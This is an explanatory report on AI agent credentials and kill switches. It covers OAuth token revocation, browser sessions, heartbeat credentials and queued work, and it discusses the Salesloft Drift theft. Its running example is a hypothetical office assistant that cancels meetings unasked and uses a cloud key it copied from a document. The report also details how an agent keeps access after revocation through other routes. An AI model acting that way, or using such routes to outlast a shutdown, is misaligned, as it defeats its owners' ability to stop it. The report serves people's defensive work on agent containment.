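# Does Revoking an AI Agent's Credentials Stop It? Granted Authority and Actual Ability to Act

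## What a credential grants and what an agent can do

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, memory and credentials to act over many steps. A credential is anything a computer system accepts as proof that a request is allowed, such as a password, key, token, cookie or certificate. Companies give agents credentials to let them send mail, change records, make purchases and run programs on other organisations' systems. When an agent does something it should not, the usual emergency measure is to revoke its credentials, which means declaring them invalid before they expire. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing agents through contracts, treats revocation as a "legal kill switch". How well revocation stops an agent depends on how much of what the agent can do requires credentials that its owner knows about and can cancel. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption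 of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute, lists how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys among its open questions.

An invented office assistant makes the problem concrete. A small company runs it to arrange the office manager's meetings, and it holds four things:

- a calendar token, a short text string that the manager issued so that the assistant can read and change the manager's calendar;
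- a browser, signed in to the company's web office suite under the manager's account, so that the assistant can fetch documents for meetings;
- an API key (a secret string that lets a program use a service) for the company's cloud hosting account, which a developer once left in a shared document, where the assistant read it and copied it into its notes;
- an email address of its own, from which it can write to anyone on the staff.

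One morning the assistant begins cancelling meetings that nobody asked it to cancel, and the manager revokes the calendar token.

### What the assistant is made of

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* divides an agent into four layers: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes it as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails. The environment is whatever the agent works in, here the company's network and accounts.

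The model only produces text. When it "uses" the calendar, it writes a structured request, which the harness carries out. The harness then returns the result as more text, and the model bases its next step on that. A run is one execution of this loop on one task. The model is usually hosted on a provider's servers, where many runs for many customers can use it at the same time.

The harness can hold the calendar token and attach it to outgoing requests without the model ever seeing it, and an administrator can list what the harness holds. But the cloud key arrived as text in a document and is now in the assistant's notes, so it isn't on any list of what the company issued to the assistant.

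### How a service checks a request

Suppose the model outputs a request to move the ten o'clock meeting to eleven. The harness turns this into a web request and attaches the calendar token. The calendar service first establishes whose request it is, which is called authentication. Some services look the token up in a database. Others check a signature that the issuer computed from the token's contents and a secret key. The service uses the matching public key to confirm that the signature belongs to those contents, and the check fails if even one character of the token has changed. The service also checks that the token has not expired and is meant for this service. It then decides whether the holder may do this particular thing, which is called authorisation. If the token's scope (its list of permitted operations) includes changing events in this calendar, the service moves the meeting.

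No step in the sequence checks why the request was made. A valid signature on the token proves that whoever made the token had the signing key. Stricter systems also require the sender to sign, which proves that the sender has a key too, but neither signature proves that the manager wants the meeting moved.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, finds this gap in each of the common mechanisms. An API key is a bearer secret, so anyone who holds it can use it, and the service cannot tell the intended agent from a hijacked one. OAuth, the usual standard for letting a program act on a user's behalf, has scopes such as "email.send", which specify an operation but not the task or the recipient. Tying a token to a key held by the sender makes a stolen token harder to replay, but does not show that the model chose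 the action for an approved purpose. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) states the rule behind all such systems: "Possession implies usability." Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, makes the same distinction for payments, between an authorised account and a step that stays within the owner's mandate.

Revoking the calendar token should make the calendar service refuse it, though how soon depends on the kind of token. The office suite, the cloud host and the mail server each check their own credentials, and the results of those checks don't change.

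### Permission and authority

Computer security had terms for this gap well before language models. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) and *Robust Composition* (Miller's 2006 doctoral dissertation) distinguish permission from authority. A program's permission covers what it can do directly to objects it can access. Its authority covers all the effects it can cause, including through other programs it is allowed to communicate with. In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write to a system's password file and Bob does not, but Bob may send Alice messages, and she writes whatever text he asks for into the file. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file even though he lacks permission, and neither of them breaks a rule.

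The idea goes back to *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979), which distinguishes acquiring the right to read information (de jure transfer) from receiving the information, typically as a copy, without acquiring that right (de facto transfer). Miller extended the distinction from information to access.

How would one find out what Bob can bring about? Miller compares several quantities by how hard they are to compute and how safe they are to rely on. Bob's current permissions are trivial to look up, but they miss everything he can do through Alice. His eventual authority is what one actually wants to know, and it is intractable, since it depends on how every program along the way will behave. What remains is to compute an upper bound. Assume that everyone who could act for Bob will do so, and trace the connections. This overstates Bob's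 reach, but if the trace does not arrive at the password file, Bob cannot get there within the rules of the system. Knowing how some intermediaries behave tightens the bound, so that the quantities nest:

eventual authority ⊆ bound that uses known behaviour ⊆ bound from connections alone

In much of the recent literature on agents, "authority" means what an owner has granted. This report therefore uses *ability to act* for what Miller calls authority, which is everything the agent can in fact bring about, with or without a credential issued to it. *Granted authority* means the actions the owner has deliberately allowed through credentials issued to the agent. The assistant's granted authority covers the calendar, the meeting documents and mail to staff. Its ability to act also includes the cloud account.

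*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between the authority an agent is granted, the authority it can reach and the authority it exercises. In real deployments, the paper explains, active tokens, delegated credentials and cached sessions all add to what an agent can reach beyond what it was granted. Its experiment is simpler and treats granted and reachable authority as the same, but it shows that even properly granted access outlasts its use. In 12 hand-built office and cloud workflows, an agent that received each permission when it first needed it still had 5.5 permissions on average when the work was over. In a mail workflow with a small open model, a planted instruction to send a second message after the legitimate one succeeded in all nine runs in which permissions persisted, and in none of the three in which each permission lapsed after its step. The lapsing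 scheme relied on advance knowledge of which permission each step required, which no real system has, so the zero is a best case.

### The confused deputy

One form of indirect reach has been known since the 1980s as the confused deputy problem. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so the operators had given it permission to write in its own directory, which held the billing records too. When a user named the billing file for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost. Hardy explains that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and had no way to indicate which one it was using.

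An agent can easily end up in the compiler's position. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee without access to the personnel database who asks an agent to list everyone's salary. The agent, which has access for its administrative work, assumes it should fulfil the request and answers.

An agent can also be the party that makes the request. If the assistant writes to a payroll program that acts on any mail from a company address, the payroll program is the deputy. Revocation helps little in that case. The user at Tymshare never had permission to write the billing file, so the user had no such permission to revoke. The compiler had the permission that made the damage possible, and it needed that permission for its work.

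### Following the credentials to their end

These ideas fit into a simple model. Each credential opens a set of actions. Some actions yield further credentials, which open further actions. An agent's ability to act is what remains reachable when one follows this to its end. Write *H*₀ for the credentials the agent holds at the start, open(*H*) for the actions that services will accept with a set *H* of credentials, and yield for the new credentials that those actions bring in. Then

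*H*ₙ₊₁ = *H*ₙ ∪ yield(open(*H*ₙ))

and one repeats the step until a round adds nothing new. Mathematicians call the result a closure. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) uses the term "escalation closure" for what an agent can climb to by successive steps, each made possible by the access it had before. The reasoning predates agents: Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, in *Heat-ray* (2009), applied it to company networks, where the users logged in to one compromised machine give an intruder access to others.

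An agent can gain new credentials through ordinary actions, which is easy to overlook. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) point out that a successful call can return an API credential, register an account, start a computer or set up another agent. In their example, a task comes with permission to spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only machine, but the machine arrives with an administrator's credential. The payment, order and delivery receipt were all correctly checked, but none of those checks covered what the machine could do.

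In the first round of the calculation for the office assistant, the calendar token opens the calendar. The browser session opens the documents and also the calendar, through its web page, because the manager's login covers the whole office suite. The cloud key opens the company's backups and lets the assistant start servers. The mailbox lets it write to staff. Every new server at this company receives its own credential, which lets it read the customer database. The second round therefore adds the database, and a third adds nothing.

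The table marks routes that depend on a colleague as "perhaps", since a colleague may or may not do what the assistant asks. It also assumes that each revocation takes effect immediately and completely.

| What the assistant can bring about | Before | After revocation of the calendar token | After the browser session ends as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the manager's calendar | token; browser; perhaps a colleague | browser; perhaps a colleague | perhaps a colleague |
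| Read documents in the office suite | browser; perhaps a colleague | browser; perhaps a colleague | perhaps a colleague |
| Read backups, start servers | cloud key | cloud key | cloud key |
| Read the customer database | credential of a new server | credential of a new server | credential of a new server |
| Write to staff | mailbox | mailbox | mailbox |

The manager's revocation closed one route to the calendar. Through its other holdings, the assistant can still produce every effect in the left-hand column, including the meeting cancellations that prompted the revocation. If it had held only the calendar token, the same revocation would have left it with no outside effects.

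The effect of ending the session also depends on when it happens. The assistant found the cloud key in a document it opened in the browser. If the session had ended before then, the assistant could not have obtained the key or reached the backups and the database. Ending the session now does not help, because the key is already in the assistant's notes.

*ResidualAuth* (2026) gives the smallest possible version of the calendar problem by comparing two systems. In both, an owner gives access to two agents, a and b, but in the second, a has also passed access on to b. A list of who has access today is the same for both systems. If the owner then revokes the grant to b, b loses access in the first system but keeps it through a in the second. Even a fuller map, which records who can reach whom directly or through others, is not enough to predict what a revocation will do. The paper proves that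 for *N* agents, at least 2^(*N*(*N*−1)/2) different arrangements (1,024 for five agents) can share one such map and yet respond differently to some later series of revocations and uses. To predict the effect of a revocation, an owner needs a record of the individual grants.

Under the contract scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI*, revoking a credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. This would end agent b's access through a, if that access counts as derived from what the owner revoked. It would not change any entry in the assistant's table, because none of them is derived from the calendar token. The browser session comes from the manager's login, the cloud key from a developer's carelessness and the mailbox from a separate account.

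A conventional program usually fails when its key stops working, even if the machine has other ways to reach the same resource. Surapani and colleagues contrast a conventional service account, which runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance, with an agent, which chooses among its tools as it goes. When a calendar service rejects an agent's token, the model receives the refusal as text and may next ask to open the calendar in the browser. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) therefore calls a control that can only refuse new requests insufficient for something that acts in a loop, and describes a stop switch that the system checks before every action.

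The model covers everything the agent could do with enough skill and persistence, so it is a poor guide to what the agent will do. It can also miss access that the agent could gain. Miller and Shapiro assume a closed world in which "only connectivity begets connectivity", meaning that a program can gain access only through access that it or someone in contact with it already has. They make an exception for plain data, to which access is limited by knowledge. Anyone who can work out a number has it, even if the number is somebody's private key. Most credentials on the internet are data of this kind, so an agent that finds a key gains the access that goes with it, even if nobody gave it the key. Many services also open accounts for strangers. A calculation based on the credentials an owner knows about can therefore miss some of the agent's access, and a clean result doesn't prove that the agent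 is contained.

### Three meanings of stopping

People who say that they want to stop an agent may have quite different things in mind, and revocation does unequally well by them.

The most modest aim is to end the agent's access to one system. For the calendar, this means ending the browser session as well as revoking the token, and telling staff not to move meetings at the assistant's request. Revocation suits this aim well, provided that somebody has identified every route to the system.

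A larger aim is to end all the agent's outside effects, which covers every system it can reach and anything it has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) compares the signals an operator typically gets with what each establishes. An acknowledged cancellation shows that some service accepted a request to cancel. A process exit shows that one process ended. Revocation shows that the issuer no longer honours one named token. An operator can receive all three signals while a message the agent queued earlier still waits for another machine to act on it. Zhu and Wang therefore want a shutdown procedure to return a verdict of finished, not finished, or indeterminate. If the procedure runs out of time without evidence, it must return indeterminate.

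The third aim is to end the computation, so that the model produces no more steps for this agent. Killing the harness does that for one run, but the model still serves other runs, which may include other copies of the same assistant.

Ending an agent's computation does not always prevent its outside effects. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six widely used agent frameworks, the software developers use to build harnesses. The functions' names and documentation suggest that no sensitive action will go through once an operator has used them, but this did not fully hold in any of the six. Some actions took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In 215 of 1,200 runs with live models, an action went through while the run was supposedly waiting for a human's approval. Those runs used tasks set up to test for the fault. The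 fault did not show up on a benchmark of ordinary customer-service work, where the models made their changes one at a time.

The inference fails in the other direction too. If the company revoked every credential in the table and left the harness running, the assistant would have no access for the moment, but it would keep working with its notes intact and would regain access with the next valid key it found. If the company shut down only the harness, any server the assistant had started with the cloud key would keep running and keep its access to the customer database.

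## What happens to tokens and browser sessions after revocation

The office assistant's table assumed that every revocation takes effect immediately and completely. Real services are often slower, because what an owner thinks of as one calendar token usually consists of several things that end at different times. OAuth creates them in this order:

1. The harness sends the manager's browser to the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens for the calendar service. The manager signs in, sees what access the assistant wants and agrees. The server records this consent as an authorisation grant.
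2. The server issues an access token, which the calendar service accepts, and usually a refresh token, which only the authorisation server accepts.
3. The harness attaches the access token to each request it makes to the calendar.
4. The access token expires, by default after an hour at Microsoft. The harness sends in the refresh token, and the server checks whether its policies still allow the access. If they do, it issues a new access token and a new refresh token, and the assistant carries on from step 3.

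The manager takes part only in the first step. The assistant can keep renewing its access for as long as the server accepts the refresh token, so an assistant whose access tokens last an hour may have access for months.

### What a revocation request changes

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way to cancel a token. The program that holds the token sends it to the authorisation server, along with proof of the program's identity. The server checks that it issued the token to that program and then invalidates it.

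The revocation request was designed to let an application clean up by cancelling its tokens when a user logs out or uninstalls it. Under the standard, countering token theft and abuse is explicitly not a general aim of the request. In the office assistant's case, its own harness would send the request. A manager who no longer trusts the harness has to withdraw the consent at the authorisation server instead, which the standard permits but does not specify.

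Revoking one token may also cancel others, depending on the server. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. A server that supports both should cancel the associated access tokens when it revokes a refresh token, but it doesn't have to cancel the refresh token when it revokes an access token. If the manager's provider revokes only the access token, the harness can use the refresh token to get a new access token, interrupting the assistant for only a few seconds.

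The server's reply is weak evidence that access has ended. The server reports success both when it has revoked a token and when the string it received was never a valid token, so an administrator who pastes in the wrong string gets the same answer. Lodderstedt and colleagues also allow for a delay during which only some of the provider's servers have received word of the revocation.

### Tokens that outlive their revocation

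Whether the calendar service refuses a revoked access token depends on how it checks tokens. In one design, the token is only a reference number, which the service must send to the issuer each time to find out what the token permits. After a revocation, the next query fails.

The alternative is a self-contained token, which carries its permissions and expiry time under the issuer's signature, so the service can check it without contacting the issuer. This avoids a query on every request and keeps the service running when the issuer is down. But revocation changes a record at the issuer that the service does not consult. The signature on a revoked token is still valid, so the token works until it expires unless somebody tells the service to refuse it. In 2013 there was no standard way to do that, and Lodderstedt and colleagues suggested short-lived access tokens instead.

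A simple formula covers both designs. Write *L* for the token's lifetime, *a* for its age when the owner revokes it, and *d* for the delay until the service can tell that the token is revoked. The remaining access *R* is then

*R* = min(*L* − *a*, *d*)

provided that the refresh token is dead too. For a service that queries the issuer every time, *d* is close to zero. For a self-contained token that nobody reports to the service, *d* is infinite, and the token's remaining life is all that limits it.

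If a self-contained token lasts 60 minutes and is revoked after 10, an agent can therefore keep using it for another 50. How much the agent can do in that time depends on its speed. The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved about 17,600 actions over 108 hours, an average of 2.7 a minute. At that rate, an agent could take about 136 actions in 50 minutes.

Other estimates of agents' speed are far higher. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, gives a rate of 5,000 operations a minute, or 250,000 in the same 50 minutes. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that even a one-minute delay allows about 6,000 calls at 100 a second. Both work for Okta, which sells identity systems. Software can reach these rates, but an agent that waits for a language model between steps is usually slower.

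An owner should also plan for the full 60 minutes, since the harness may have renewed the token just before the revocation. The number of actions an agent takes can matter less than what it obtains from one of them. The office assistant, for example, found the cloud key by reading one document.

### Why a browser session can survive a disabled account

The assistant's browser session depends on a cookie, a string that a website sends to the browser after a login. The browser returns the cookie with every later request, and the site accepts it in place of a new login.

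Many companies have staff sign in to all their applications through one central service, such as Microsoft's Entra ID. A user who logs in this way receives two cookies, one from Entra and one from the application. The application then controls access by its own rules, and it might not send the browser back to Entra while its own cookie is valid. Microsoft's guide to emergency revocation therefore warns that Entra "can't directly revoke a session token issued by an application".

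If an administrator disables an account in Entra, the user can't get new tokens through it, but an application the user has already opened may keep working until its cookie expires. The application can end the session sooner if it is notified of the change and its administrators have configured it to respond. Microsoft's service for sending these notifications typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes. For applications outside that service, the guide recommends that companies set up a manual process for removing users.

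Revoking the office assistant's access is harder because it uses the manager's own login. Disabling the account would lock out the manager too. Revoking all the account's refresh tokens is less drastic, but it also affects the manager's devices. If the assistant had its own account, the company could disable that account without interrupting anyone's work.

### Telling services about a revocation

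Microsoft's main way to reduce the delay is continuous access evaluation, in which Entra notifies services of important changes. Microsoft's mail, document and chat services (Exchange, SharePoint and Teams) subscribe to events such as a disabled account, a changed password or an administrator's decision to revoke all of a user's refresh tokens. When a token for that user next arrives, the service checks for these events and can refuse the token before it expires. The client program must then return to Entra, which asks the user to log in again.

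This reduces *d* in the formula. Microsoft aims for a near-real-time response but says that an event can take up to 15 minutes to spread. At the Hugging Face rate, that is about 41 actions instead of 136. The gain can be larger for services that would otherwise wait for expiry. In one of Microsoft's examples, a token with 75 minutes left stops working early because the user's password has leaked. Without the feature, Azure DevOps, a service for software teams, may take up to an hour to react to a deleted account, according to Microsoft's documentation.

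Outlook supports the feature in a browser, but Word, Excel and PowerPoint do not. The feature also excludes guest accounts, so it would not cover an agent working as a guest in another company's workspace. Changes to a user's group memberships can take up to a day to reach the services, so removing an agent from a group takes effect much more slowly than revoking its session.

Many agents sign in with a program's identity, which Entra calls a service principal, rather than a user's. Collab365 Spaces' *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft's updated guidance covers service principals too. If a supported program declares that it can handle early refusals, Entra can cut off its access to Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft's cloud data, within minutes of an administrator disabling it. The feature has licensing limits, and the program's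 developers have to request it.

Because events now end access under continuous evaluation, Microsoft also lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours. Microsoft says this makes applications more stable without weakening security. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) questions whether longer lifetimes are always good. By the formula, a 28-hour token is safer than a one-hour token without events, as long as the events arrive. If an event failed to arrive, a token revoked ten minutes after it was issued would work for another 27 hours and 50 minutes.

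Undoing a revocation made on a false alarm also takes time. When an administrator re-enables an account right after disabling it, Exchange typically takes 35 to 40 minutes to recognise that the account is enabled again.

### What products sold as kill switches do

Several companies now sell ways to cut off an agent, and their documentation describes the limits. Okta's kill switch for AI agents is manual. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The agent then cannot get new tokens, but the ones it already holds stay valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them separately. Suspicious behaviour does not trigger the switch. Okta plans to add automatic triggers. Until it does, it advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff.

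Keycard, which issues credentials to agents on behalf of companies, has a single control that withdraws an agent's access to one resource for one user. Once access is withdrawn, a server that requests a credential from Keycard for every call fails at its next call. A token the agent already holds works until it expires, which by default is 24 hours after it was issued. Customers who need a hard limit can shorten the credential's lifetime for each resource, according to Keycard's *Revoke once, access stops*.

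Keycard cannot revoke credentials that an agent obtained elsewhere, so it could not disable the cloud key that the office assistant got from the shared document. If Keycard has passed on a token from another provider, such as Google or GitHub, the customer also has to cancel it in that provider's settings. If Keycard has handed out a fixed password or key, someone has to replace that password or key.

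Keycard also logs when the owner withdraws access and, in a separate log, records that the agent's next request failed for that reason. These logs are better evidence than the success reply in the OAuth standard, but they cover only requests for new credentials, not calls made with old ones.

### Ways to shorten the remaining access

The simplest remedy is to issue tokens with shorter lifetimes. Five-minute tokens would cut the worst case from an hour to five minutes, without any change to the services that accept them. But agents would have to renew their tokens twelve times as often, and an outage at the issuer would stop every agent within five minutes. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes before it adopted continuous evaluation, and calls them a "blunt object" that made its products less reliable without eliminating the risk.

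A credential can also expire after a set number of uses. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) regards revocation as a largely unsolved problem for agents that pass on tokens, and it recommends use limits because time limits work poorly for fast agents. A credential good for 20 operations permits at most 20 after a revocation, however fast the agent is. But services that accept the same credential must share a count of its uses, which brings back much of the communication that self-contained tokens were meant to avoid. The owner must also guess in advance how many operations a legitimate task requires.

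#### Heartbeats

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes credentials that stop working unless the program that started the agent keeps renewing them. Every ten seconds, that program signs a short message called a heartbeat. The agent must include a recent heartbeat whenever it proves its identity to a service, so the operator can stop the agent by stopping the heartbeats. The service checks the signature with a stored public key and the heartbeat's age with its own clock, so it does not have to contact anyone.

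The bound follows from how the service counts time. It divides time into intervals of length Δ*h*, here 10 seconds, and accepts a heartbeat up to *W*max old, here 30 seconds or three intervals. A heartbeat from interval 100 therefore works through interval 103. If the operator stops the signing program at the very start of interval 100, just after it has signed, the agent has four full intervals left. A service whose clock is slow by ε seconds will accept the heartbeat for that much longer, so that

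*R* ≤ *W*max + Δ*h* + ε

With these settings the limit is 40 seconds plus the clock error, and the longest delay Deochake measured was 39.2 seconds.

Deochake also tried the scheme, with a shorter limit of 20 seconds, on five agents running on a small OpenAI model. After the program directing them was shut down, agents with ordinary one-hour OAuth tokens made 175 more calls during the 44.7 seconds observed, and their tokens were still valid for almost an hour. Agents with heartbeats made 48 calls in the first 11.9 seconds and none after that. In another test, an agent given a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors kept trying, but all ten attempts failed.

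This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of heartbeats. The shutdown ended the directing program but left the OAuth tokens to expire, and Deochake's 90-fold improvement compares 40 seconds with a full hour. A service that checked every token with its issuer could refuse revoked ones at once, though heartbeats do better when the service cannot reach the issuer.

The scheme can block honest agents, because every agent that depends on heartbeats freezes if none arrive for 40 seconds. In simulations with a tenth of all heartbeats lost, services wrongly refused 0.15 per cent of attempts. Operators can reduce this by handing out heartbeats in advance or granting a grace period, but both lengthen the time a stopped agent can continue. The scheme also needs accurate clocks. A service whose clock is 30 seconds slow would accept a stopped agent for up to 70 seconds. Anyone who steals the signing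 key can make new heartbeats, and stopping them requires a message to every service. Above all, each service has to adopt the check. The 40 seconds also start only when the operator acts, so the time taken to notice the problem adds to the delay.

#### Tokens tied to a key

If a service requires a signature made with the sender's private key as well as the token, a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. Office 365 for IT Pros describes Microsoft's version, which ties refresh tokens to a device so that attackers on other devices cannot exchange stolen ones for access tokens.

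By itself, this protection does nothing against an agent that misbehaves in its own harness, because the harness has the key. But it also lets the owner disable tokens by destroying the key. In the design of *Agent Authenticator* (2026), the keys sit in secure hardware, which destroys them when the company's login service notifies it that the company has revoked the agent's session. Tokens already issued then become useless even if they have not expired, since nobody can produce the signatures that must accompany them. This requires suitable hardware wherever the agent runs, services that check the signatures, and a notice that reaches the hardware.

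#### Shared signals

The OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, has a common format for such notices called the Shared Signals Framework. It lets one company's login system tell another company's services about a revocation. Continuous access evaluation uses a related standard. A notice can get lost on the way, and *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested what happens then.

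Liu and colleagues set up eight gateways, programs that stand between agents and their tools and store records of who has access. Two receivers took in revocation notices, and each passed them on to four gateways. The researchers cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways, then revoked a session. Both receivers confirmed the notice and stored it, so the delivery looked successful to the sender. Yet in each of 30 rounds, 112 of the 225 calls that followed took effect, and a repetition on new machines gave the same result.

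That share shows how large a failure a successful delivery can mask, but not how often notices get lost in practice, because the experiment assigned 112 of the calls to the disconnected gateways in advance. A further test used an agent that chose its next step after each result. When the gateways had the notice, they refused all 31 calls the agent made after the revocation. When they did not, the agent made 344 calls and changed files or databases 145 times.

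Liu and colleagues also prove that better monitoring of deliveries cannot solve this. Suppose the same notice is sent, received and stored in two cases, but every gateway applies it in the first, while in the second one gateway never gets it and lets a call through. The records are identical up to the point of storage, so no check that stops there can distinguish the cases. Liu and colleagues therefore count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and separate observation of the files and databases shows no further effects during a set period. This holds only for gateways that the owner has listed.

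If a revocation notice is lost, the revoked agent keeps its access. Combining notices with short-lived tokens limits that access to the token's remaining life. Heartbeats have the opposite problem, because a lost heartbeat removes access from an agent that should still have it.

The table shows the formula's results for these arrangements, assuming that the owner revokes both tokens ten minutes after the access token was issued and that the agent works at the average rate of the Hugging Face intrusion.

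| Arrangement | Longest remaining access | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Service checks every token with the issuer | until the next request | 0 |
| Heartbeats at Deochake's default settings, accurate clocks | 40 seconds | 2 |
| Self-contained tokens lasting 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 14 |
| Microsoft's 28-hour token, event arrives | 15 minutes | 41 |
| Self-contained token lasting 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 136 |
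| Keycard's default 24-hour token, already held | 23 hours 50 minutes | 3,900 |
| 28-hour token, event never arrives | 27 hours 50 minutes | 4,500 |

Every figure is for one known token, but as Zhu and Wang point out, that token may already have created another token or started a job that no longer uses it.

### Mass revocation in the Salesloft Drift theft

The best public case for revocation comes from a theft in 2025. Businesses put Drift, an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft, on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many gave it OAuth tokens for their customer records hosted by Salesforce, and human intruders stole its tokens. The agent had not misbehaved, but a service that receives a stolen token is in much the same position as one that receives a token from a misbehaving agent.

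Salesloft's investigators found that the break-in began in the company's code repositories between March and June 2025 (Clari/Salesloft, *Trust Center*). The intruders then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruders exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

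On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. This cut off access through Drift to every customer's Salesforce data at once, without customers having to do anything or even know about the theft. Few other measures could have taken effect at hundreds of companies that quickly. But the last export for which Google gives a date took place two days earlier, so it is unclear whether the revocation interrupted a theft in progress or prevented the next one.

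Kolhe cites the case as proof that companies lack a shared way to revoke credentials, because each affected organisation accepted Drift's tokens independently. This argument fits the systems outside Salesforce better than Salesforce, where central revocation worked. Revocation was slower elsewhere. On 28 August, Google found that the intruders had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a few Google accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, eight days after the mass revocation at Salesforce.

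Salesloft later replaced the keys Drift used to identify itself to other services, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens. But some customers had connected Drift to other products with API keys, and Salesloft could not cancel those keys. It asked the customers to cancel them in each product's settings.

The companies also disabled far more than the stolen tokens. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* announced on 27 August that the company had disabled its connection to Drift, and a day later that it had disabled all its connections to Salesloft's products as a precaution. Salesloft had found no sign of malicious activity in its main sales platform, but its customers could no longer exchange records with Salesforce, and their sales forecasts became stale or inaccessible. Drift was offline from 5 to 16 September.

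None of this could recover the stolen data, which contained more credentials because companies had pasted passwords and keys into support cases and other records they kept at Salesforce. Larsen and colleagues report that the intruders searched the data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data service Snowflake, and judge that collecting credentials was the main purpose of the theft. Different services had issued these credentials, so cancelling Drift's tokens left them valid.

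Owners of the leaked credentials could cancel them only after learning which ones had leaked. According to Kolhe, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, learned of the theft on 23 August, three days after the mass revocation. It found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data. Xcitium's *Salesloft-Drift Data Breach* reports that Cloudflare replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

Others may have been less thorough. In November 2025, Salesforce noticed unusual activity in applications from Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships. Gainsight had been one of the victims of the Drift theft, according to Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025). The extortion group ShinyHunters told reporters that it had used secrets from that theft to get into another 285 Salesforce accounts, according to the news site teiss. Salesforce confirmed only that intruders may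 have reached some customers' data through Gainsight's connection. It responded as it had in August and revoked all of Gainsight's tokens, according to TechRepublic's *Salesforce Confirms New Breach Linked to Gainsight Apps* (2025). If the group's claim is true, it was still using secrets from the Drift theft to get into more accounts three months after the tokens used to steal those secrets had stopped working.

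## Work and access the agent has already handed on

Once every service refuses an agent's token, the agent can no longer use it to gain access, but work it has already requested may still run. A service usually checks a credential when it accepts a request, and may carry out the request much later under the service's own permissions. If the owner revokes the agent's token in the meantime and nothing checks it again, the action goes ahead.

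Suppose the office assistant had started to arrange a weekly staff meeting in a hired room before it began to misbehave. The calendar service lets anyone with a suitable token reserve rooms from a hire firm.

1. The assistant starts a scheduling agent and gives it a token that covers only Thursdays.
2. The scheduling agent starts a room agent, whose token covers only room bookings and the meetings that clash with them.
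3. The room agent books a room for every Thursday. The hire firm reserves a deposit of $600 on the company's card, which it will collect on Friday.
4. The room agent puts twelve cancellations of clashing meetings into a queue, a waiting list of jobs. At six in the evening a worker program will carry them out with its own permission to edit calendars.

The manager revokes the assistant's calendar token at noon.

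| What exists at noon | Does the revocation stop it? | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own requests with the token | yes, after the usual delay | |
| The scheduling agent's token | only if the service checks where it came from | revoking that token too |
| The room agent's token | only if the service checks the whole chain | revoking that token too |
| Twelve queued cancellations | no | deleting them before six, or a new check by the worker |
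| The weekly booking | no | deleting it from the calendar |
| The $600 deposit | no | cancelling the reservation before Friday |

A rule that cancels every derived credential, such as the one in *Law at the Speed of AI*, would cover both sub-agents' tokens. It would not affect the last three rows, because a queued job is not a credential. The company could instead revoke the worker's credential, but that would also stop everyone else's queued jobs.

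### Where a request passes its last check

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, calls the last point at which anyone can still prevent an effect its "effect frontier". A revocation can stop an action only if some check takes place after the revocation and before that point. Santos-Grueiro looked for such a check in widely used infrastructure software. In each trial, Santos-Grueiro paused work that had already passed its permission check, changed the permissions or cleared the queue, waited for the system to report success, and then let the work continue.

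Kafka stores streams of messages on several servers. In all ten trials, it still stored the stalled message after every server had applied the removal of the sender's permission. Kubernetes runs programs across groups of machines. In all 30 trials, a request admitted under the old permissions still saved its change. NATS passes messages between programs. After an operator had emptied its queue, NATS could report no stored or pending messages, but a job that a worker had already picked up still published its result in all 30 trials. The office's queue could behave the same way if the manager emptied it at one minute past six.

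Santos-Grueiro held the requests back on purpose, so these counts show that the systems permit late effects but don't measure how often they occur. An ordinary request takes effect soon after the system checks it. Agents can lengthen that gap to hours or days by queueing and scheduling work.

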